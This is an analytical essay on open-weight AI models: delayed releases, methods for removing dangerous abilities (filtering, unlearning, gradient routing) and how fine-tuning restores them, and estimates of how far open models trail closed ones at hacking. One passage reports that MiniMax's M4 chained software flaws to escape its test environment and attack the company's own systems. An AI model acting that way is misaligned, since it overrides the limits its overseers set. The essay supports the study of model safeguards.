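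Outsiders can also undermine a delay by developing the last open version themselves. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular cloud management tool, from an open licence to the Business Source License, which delays each version's open release by four years. Other developers used the last open version to build a competitor, OpenTofu, with corporate sponsors and the support of the Linux Foundation. Similar efforts with HashiCorp's other programs attracted little interest. The threat is weaker still for AI models, because outsiders may lack the computing power to match a newer model. EleutherAI, for example, lacked the computing power to match GPT-3.

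### How a delay becomes permanent

A company can stop making delayed releases without announcing it. OPSI, a system for managing networks of computers, once let customers pay for new features, which they would receive first and everyone else would receive later. Schoen and colleagues found no recent offers of this kind, and the project now appears to sell proprietary extensions by subscription. They do not report that it broke a promise to release any particular feature. But it seems to have stopped using delayed release, so people who don't subscribe can no longer expect to get the extensions by waiting.

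The same could happen with Grok 3. As a model ages, fewer people want it, so xAI faces less pressure to publish it. Publishing it should also cost the company less business, which makes a long delay harder to explain. xAI may be concerned that an old model can still reveal design choices its successors share. It's also possible that nobody at the company thinks an outdated model is worth the effort of preparing a release.

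A contract can make the promise enforceable. In the 1990s volunteers built KDE, a desktop for Linux computers, using Qt, a code library owned by the company Trolltech. They worried about depending on one company, so a KDE foundation negotiated agreements with Trolltech and later owners of Qt that required an open release within twelve months of any proprietary one. If Trolltech largely stopped developing Qt for more than a year, the foundation could publish it under a permissive licence. Qt's owners generally did more than the agreements required, and no late release or end to development ever tested them. Musk made his promise about Grok 3 in posts on X, which do not give anyone outside the company a comparable right to publish the weights.

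## Can a dangerous ability be withheld from a model whose weights are public?

With a rolling delay, the public eventually gets the whole model. A developer worried about one ability, such as designing viruses or breaking into computers, may prefer to release the model immediately with that ability permanently removed. It then has to remove the ability without damaging the model's other abilities, and thoroughly enough that outsiders who have the weights find it hard to train back in.

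To withhold a dangerous ability from a model whose weights are public, the developer has to make the model worse at the task itself. Training it to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough, because the model still has the ability and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Four ways to take something out

The most thorough method is to filter the training data. Before training begins, software deletes documents about the dangerous subject, so the model never learns their contents. The developer must choose what to delete long before it can test the finished model, and if it deletes too little, it may have to train again from the beginning.

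Removing too much training data can also weaken abilities the developer wants to keep. In November 2022 Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter.

Unlearning takes much less computation because it starts from a finished model. The developer trains the model a little further so that its answers on the dangerous subject become useless while its other answers stay roughly the same. But its answers on related subjects tend to get worse too, because a model's knowledge isn't cleanly separated by subject.

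A developer can also train a model so that an ability is confined to weights that can later be deleted. Normally each training document slightly adjusts weights throughout the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique that makes documents on a chosen subject adjust only a reserved set of weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. It can then publish the reduced model and keep the full one, both from a single training run.

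Finally, the developer can publish most of a model and run the missing component on its own server. Anyone who needs that component must send data to the server, so the developer keeps control of its use. Users get the model's full ability but lose the privacy and independence that are usually their reasons for wanting the weights. The component also may not stay secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out one layer of each of two small OpenAI models from the hosted service's answers, for less than $20. That layer was mathematically simple, and the same method could not copy a whole model, but a developer that splits a model has to withhold a component that is hard to reconstruct from its behaviour.

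### Chameleon learns to draw again

In June 2024 Meta released Chameleon, a model it had trained on a mix of text and images. Meta's own version could generate both, but the company restricted the public version to generating text as a precaution.

About three weeks later, Chern, Su and colleagues released *Anole* (2024), a version of Chameleon modified to generate images. They adjusted fewer than 40 million of the smaller model's roughly 7 billion parameters by training on about 6,000 images for around half an hour on eight processors. Their evidence was mostly sample images, so it is unclear how close Anole came to the version Meta withheld.

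Restoring Chameleon's ability to generate images took little work because Meta had not removed it. The model had already learned how pictures are composed and how they relate to words, and that knowledge was spread through the weights Meta published. Fortify exploited a similar oversight when it unlocked the full-strength ciphers Netscape had left in its export browser.

### Unlearned knowledge comes back

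Unlearning goes further than Meta's approach because it is meant to damage the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues tested this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, covering knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but not dangerous to publish. They also developed an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal response to text on chosen subjects, and applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model.

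| Questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 63.7% | 31.2% | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 25% |

The small drop in general knowledge is an average over dozens of subjects, and the losses were concentrated in subjects close to the targeted material. The model also lost much of its elementary knowledge of virology and computer security, which a nursing student or a network administrator might need.

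The unlearning was also easy to reverse. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the lost ability from models treated with RMU by training them very briefly on unrelated material.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. The researchers took a model trained on an unwanted subject and trained it to imitate one that had never been exposed to that subject. The two then behaved almost identically, but the imitator relearned the subject much faster because it had kept most of the underlying knowledge. When the researchers instead trained a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, it picked up the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. On some tasks it resisted relearning as well as a model trained only on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing.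 Ordinary unlearning needs far less, so this method gives up most of the computing that unlearning saves over filtering.

Others have tried to build the resistance into the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues soon found that small changes to the attack's settings could defeat this method and others like it (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). Outsiders who have the weights can spend years trying attacks that the developer didn't think to test.

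### What the model never read

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from groups including EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats. They used a list of specialist terms to flag documents, and in one version of the filter they then used a second AI model to choose which flagged documents to delete. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

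The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training could resist.

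That is a great improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Restoring filtered knowledge takes an outsider much more work than removing a refusal, but still far less than building the model.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied after training. When the researchers included relevant text with a question, the filtered models could use it. Combining the filter with a defence added after training made this harder, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with text.

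Moonshot's newest open-weight model has roughly three trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from each document, so a few documents that slip past the filter could do more damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with an improved form of gradient routing. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, the model also tends to use them for unlabelled documents on that subject, so labelling mistakes matter less.

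The researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to the reserved weights and deleted them. When some labels were wrong, this removed more biology than filtering did for a given loss of other knowledge. The model then needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to relearn the subject as one treated with RMU. But the model was 27 times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and biology as a whole is easier to remove than the few parts of it that could help someone make a weapon. The method would appeal to companies mainly because it would produce a public and a withheld version together, but it is too early to say that it works on models as large as those they sell.

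OpenAI filtered some text about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers out of the training data for gpt-oss, but assumed that outsiders would try to restore whatever it removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before the weights were released in August 2025. They trained it on biological tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, so it could look up facts the filter had removed. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

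The resulting model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its own "high" risk level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time.

Such a study is more useful for decisions about release than an unmodified model's score, because outsiders can modify the weights once they are public. It provides little evidence of how much the filter contributed, since there was no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. It also measured only what OpenAI could do with the methods of mid-2025, and anyone can keep improving the published weights with later methods.

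Thinking Machines, an American company, fine-tuned its own open-weight Inkling models in a similar way before concluding that the models were unlikely to add material risk. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) nonetheless calls the removal of dangerous abilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Proteins and genomes

Some of the clearest attempts to filter training data involve models of biological sequences rather than language. Their developers can sort the data more easily because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

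In June 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale published ESM3-open, which predicts and designs proteins. It was the smallest model in its family, with 1.4 billion parameters. The largest, with 98 billion, stayed closed. EvolutionaryScale also trained the open model without proteins from viruses or from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025), Hayes, Rao and colleagues found that leaving out these proteins weakened the model's predictions about viral proteins and left its other abilities largely intact.

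The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained Evo 2, a model of up to 40 billion parameters, on about nine trillion letters of DNA. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model was close to guessing when it predicted how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses.

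Two groups then tried to restore the missing knowledge. Black, Hanke and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences. The model became better at modelling viruses it had not seen and gained some skill at a prediction task that could be relevant to misuse, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) judged the exclusion more harshly, finding that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge and that the unmodified weights already contained some useful information about viruses.

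A model trained without viral sequences probably still learns something about viruses because they use the same genetic code as the cells they infect. Neither study shows that anyone could design a working virus with a restored model, and a score of 0.6 is poor. But the excluded sequences are not secret, so people who want to add them need only time and skill, and a competent laboratory may not need much of either.

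Virologists pay the same cost for legitimate work. A group that studies vaccines must either restore the missing knowledge itself or use another tool.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

In the autumn of 2026 Chinese developers applied filtering to far larger models, this time to limit hacking ability. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model improves by trial and reward. It kept general programming in both. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

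Moonshot also tested a similar version without these restrictions. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the public version 81.0%. The public version missed twice as much of the test (19.0% against 9.5%) but could still do most of it.

The public version also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched in mid-July. The filter therefore removed less hacking ability than Moonshot had gained in about three months. If that holds beyond one test, the public could expect the next model or the one after to match the withheld version's hacking ability, even if Moonshot filters those too.

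The only independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking among these results came after Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI tested the model on three simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, with protections such as real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected users in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach this level.

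Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives some of the scores. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version of that network, and neither model completed the hardest range. With only ten attempts each, a difference of one success is too small to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the scores can show at most that the models are "comparable".

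K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not need to modify it or trick it into helping. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. These results are for the model as Moonshot published it. Someone who fine-tuned the missing material back in might do better, but AISI did not measure by how much.

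Moonshot can fairly say that it kept to its stated aim. Anthropic already had stronger models than Mythos 5, so K3.1 Pro did not extend the absolute frontier, which includes closed models. But K3.1 Pro was a considerable advance over the models that anyone could already download.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been much weaker. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI placed K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that the assessment included 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 never managed to run code of its choice in these tasks, whereas the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. AISI used different tests on K3.1 Pro, so the two models' scores can't be compared directly. Still, K3.1 Pro was better at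 hacking than K3, even though Moonshot had removed its hacking data between the two models.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released Hy4 on 4 November after applying what sounds like a stricter filter to its training data. It limited cybersecurity data to "defensive" content and removed material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Exploit development means writing programs that take advantage of a flaw. Defenders routinely do the other two, taking suspicious programs apart to see what they do and attacking their own networks to find weak points. Without a comparison like Moonshot's or an outside test like AISI's, it is impossible to say how much ability Tencent removed.

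### Programming and hacking

Filtering had a large effect in *Deep Ignorance* but little effect on K3.1 Pro. This may be partly because O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with exam questions, while Moonshot and AISI tested whether a model could complete a task. A model may do badly on an exam and still solve a practical problem in the same subject. There are also reasons to think that hacking is harder to separate from the rest of a model than specialised biology is.

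The biological knowledge that worries people appears mostly in recognisable documents, and a model can write a letter or a spreadsheet formula without it. Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming skills. To find or repair a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does in unusual circumstances and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. A long attack on a network also requires the general persistence that companies train into programming assistants, which try a command, read the error message and try something else.

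Filtering the training data can remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but it can't remove the ability to read code carefully without ruining the model for programmers, who are among its most important customers. Moonshot chose to keep general coding skills, so its model probably kept much of its hacking ability too.

Models can also practice hacking more easily than biology. When a model attacks a test system, a computer can tell within seconds whether it succeeded, so the model can learn from enormous numbers of attempts without a human teacher. The Chinese developer MiniMax makes this point about code-breaking in *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* (2026): "The script either recovers the target secret or it does not". The same automatic feedback would help an outsider rebuild a missing skill. In biology the equivalent check is often a laboratory experiment,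 which takes days or weeks and requires equipment that most people don't have.

The contrast between hacking and biology is only partial. Moonshot's filter lowered the score, so some part of hacking must depend on specialised material, and a broader filter might remove more. Biology isn't wholly separable either, judging by what remained in Evo 2. In any subject, a language model that reasons well and can search the web may reconstruct much of what its developer deleted. Thinking Machines limits its hopes for filtering and unlearning to abilities that "depend on specialized knowledge", which seems right. As models get better at general reasoning, developers may be able to withhold fewer abilities this way.

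### What MiniMax is keeping back

MiniMax appears to be attempting something harder than Moonshot did, because its new model already had the abilities the company wanted to withhold. MiniMax launched the 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 at the beginning of December 2026. During testing and reinforcement learning, the model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also found and repaired serious flaws in widely used open-source programs. MiniMax was most alarmed that the model combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, and it strengthened its defences as a result.

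MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the general version of M4 and would supply them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), relying on another outlet, calls the version with these capabilities a "cyber edition".

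MiniMax has not yet released the weights of even the restricted version. Customers can use it through MiniMax's programming tool and its API, and the company plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). On 5 December the testing firm Artificial Analysis still listed M4 as a closed-weight model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). In its launch announcement, *MiniMax M4* (2026), MiniMax places the model at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models", but calling it open-source is premature until people can download it.

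The restrictions have not made M4 an obviously poor programmer. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, level with K3.1 Pro. On a test of changes to whole software projects, M4 scored 33% and K3.1 Pro 25%, but on a test of command-line work, M4 scored 56% and K3.1 Pro 68%. The unrestricted model has no public scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the restrictions lowered M4's performance.

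Press accounts do not explain how MiniMax weakened the public version, and the method will largely determine whether the restriction survives the release of the weights. If the company put a filter in front of its hosted service, the filter will not apply to downloaded copies of the model. If it used unlearning, RMU's record suggests that outsiders could undo much of it quickly.

A third possibility is to leave a specialist in hacking out of the public version. MiniMax could in principle do this because it built its model by training specialist models in 28 fields and then merging them. This would be closer to never having taught the skill. But the public version would still include the programming specialists, and Moonshot's experience suggests that it would therefore keep a lot of hacking ability.

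On 20 November, MiniMax published results from a more restricted model, MiniMax's Internal Model (MIM), which it describes as "internal-only". MIM looks for weaknesses in the mathematical design of encryption. MiniMax tested it on schemes that researchers had entered in NIST's competitions to choose new standards, and MIM found the first practical attacks on several of them. For Waterfall-256, a hash function that previously had only theoretical attacks, MIM produced collisions in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core.

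CoinLab reports that MIM has no public weights or API, though qualified researchers can ask for access by email. MiniMax published the attack code, so others can check the results without using the model that found them. The company also stressed that the broken schemes were competition and research designs, not mainstream standards such as AES or RSA.

MIM could be an earlier or unrestricted form of M4, since both broke published encryption schemes and MiniMax revealed them two weeks apart. These similarities don't settle the question, and MIM could equally be a separate model. In either case, the work supports the view that such skills are hard to isolate. MiniMax says that breaking a cipher takes mathematical reasoning and the ability to write working code, and a model without those abilities would have little commercial value.

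If MiniMax gives the chosen institutions the weights of the fuller M4, rather than access through its own servers, a single leak could make that version public, as happened with LLaMA. Export controls that China proposed in October may also partly explain why the release is restricted to Chinese institutions. The controls would cover AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities and, if adopted in that form, could limit whom MiniMax may supply abroad.

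## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, and is the gap narrowing?

Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5 was released. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag in general. Their estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, and the groups disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which tests they used and how they counted the months.

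### Counting the months

The lag is usually measured by counting back from an open model's release to the date a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

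By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly. An estimate made on the day such a model is released therefore gives the lag at its lowest, while an average over several months also covers the days between releases.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, started from the closed model instead and measured the time until an open one matched it. On their selection of tests, an open model passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and another passed GPT-5.2 after six months. This measure is closer to what a developer withholding a model wants to know, which is how long its lead will last. But no open model has matched the newest closed ones yet, and an average that excludes them may leave out the longest leads.

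The best closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can change the lag by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data published in May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Of these two closed models, only Gemini 3 Pro had reached K2.6's level, and it came out five months before K2.6. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have been the first to reach its level, and the lag would have been more than eight months. K2.6's score is uncertain by much more than two points, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3.

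### Two models, many answers

The choice of test can matter even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind closed models on Artificial Analysis's main public index when it came out in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, was 3.4 months behind.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the leading closed models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put it level with closed models that were only two months old.

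CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. On one set of mathematics competition problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 100%. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate the two models. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

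To combine tests of such different difficulty, CAISI used a method developed for school examinations. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI puts models' abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them.

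CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, tested both open models only on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate results for short tests of individual skills and for complete attacks on simulated networks.

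| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public general index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | no separate estimate | about 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

The public index and CAISI's general tests disagree even about which model was further behind at its release.

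Open models generally trail by more on tests whose questions are kept private. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, they were about eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on similar tasks, or by accidentally including the questions in its training data. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their public scores than developers of closed ones do.

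Part of the difference could come from how researchers run the tests. Some use outside companies to host the open models so that their questions stay private, and a faulty set-up can lower the models' scores. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month gap, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

Benchmarks may also miss what makes a model useful at work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, who still preferred Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. Epoch tried six models on eleven tasks from its staff's jobs. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the best closed ones did well at coding and data analysis (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eleven tasks is a small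 sample, but they are harder to train for than a public benchmark.

### Epoch's general estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of three months since January 2023. By May 2026, it put the average lag since the start of that year at four months and the average gap on its index at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

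For the May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these samples.

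This rule is generous, because an open model can pass it even when it is probably worse than the closed one. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. That change is larger than the rise from three months to four between the 2025 and 2026 estimates, so the rise is weak evidence that open models were falling behind.

Open-weight models can lag further on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

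### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects differences between kinds of test more than statistical error. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated network it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months old.

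AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long attack. It also had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gave the longer figure less weight.

Three months later, Epoch estimated a longer lag using a version of its index that covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identified GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, with a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Axios had reported in August that the same model was nearly as good at hacking as American AI. Both can be true, because models released months apart can differ by only two points.

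AISI's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about seven weeks. If Epoch had counted from the release of the model's weights at the end of August, the lag would have been roughly five months, well within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

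Both institutions treat Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, as a landmark. AISI counted its advance in hacking among the largest it had seen. Open-weight models were still far behind it in the summer. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Kimi K3 scored 32% later in July. In an attack on a simulated company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

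GLM-5.3 came closer, but it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, still below Mythos Preview's 165. In November, K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Mythos 5 was presumably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model most likely matched the April model at attacking networks within about seven months. This result does not establish that K3.1 Pro can match Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, because success on a simulated network also depends on other skills.

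The closed frontier had moved on by then. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the cybersecurity index in October.

A model that is several months behind can still be dangerous, because an attacker only needs one that is good enough for the job. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

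### From months to hours of work

A lag in months is easier to interpret when converted into the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

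Let L be the lag and D the doubling time, both in months. If an open model matches the closed frontier of L months ago, today's closed frontier can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as an open model can (2^(4/3.6)). A lag of 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's estimate for hacking, raises the ratio to about 3.5. If the best closed model can complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, an open model four months behind could complete tasks of about 11 hours, and one 6.5 months behind could complete tasks of about 7 hours. The figures for the 6.5-month lag are only illustrative, because METR's tasks are mostly not hacking and progress in hacking may be faster or slower.

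If progress speeds up, the ratio of closed to open models' task lengths grows even when the lag in months stays the same. In September, Mozilla estimated from METR's data that open models were 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. Those estimates give a ratio of 1.74. With the faster doubling time METR reported in November, the same 4.4-month lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

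Lyptus Research directly measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Open models could therefore complete tasks about half as long as closed models could.

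The same research shows that these results depend heavily on how much computing a test allows. GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the measured rate of progress, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag between open and closed models. A fair comparison therefore needs to give both kinds of model similar budgets.

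It is not obvious whether those budgets should be equal in tokens or in money. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts could help a great deal with a step that V4 Pro completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

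### What outsiders cannot test

These estimates date closed models from when they became available, at least to selected users, but the developers had the models earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5 in June.

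The delay before a company releases a model can be as long as the lag that outsiders measure between closed and open models. If a company has a model for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it five months after the release, outsiders would report a five-month lag, even though the company had the ability nine months before it appeared in public weights.

The comparison may leave out the best models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and gives this as a reason its estimate of the gap may be too low. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption are further evidence that public scores understate how capable these companies' best models are.

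Public estimates are therefore lower bounds on how far open models trail the best withheld ones, provided the test scores are accurate. Inaccurate scores could make an estimate too high or too low. AISI, for example, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not optimise its set-up for them. Developers of open models also have unreleased versions, including the unrestricted K3.1 Pro, but these do not shorten the lag for someone who can use only published weights.

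Unreleased models also make the trend harder to read. If closed developers started waiting three months longer before each release, the measured lag would fall by up to three months, even if open developers got no faster. Cloutier and colleagues thought longer safety testing had not caused the recent decline in their figures, because OpenAI had waited even longer to release GPT-4. If companies now withhold their strongest models indefinitely, that comparison will not be enough to rule out withholding as a cause of a shrinking lag.

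### Narrowing on some measures

The strongest claim that the gap is narrowing comes from Cloutier and colleagues. They divide recent AI history into three eras and conclude that, in each, open models caught up with the first leading closed model in half the time it took in the era before. In the second era, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In the third, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, or six to match GPT-5.2. The downward trend is clear, but it rests on very few eras, and the size of the latest drop depends on which closed model is counted as the start of the third.

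On a different set of tests, open models appear to have matched o1 much sooner. Raschka's index put DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind closed models when it came out in January 2025, which is the time since OpenAI had released the preview version of o1. That lag is about half as long as the one Cloutier and colleagues found.

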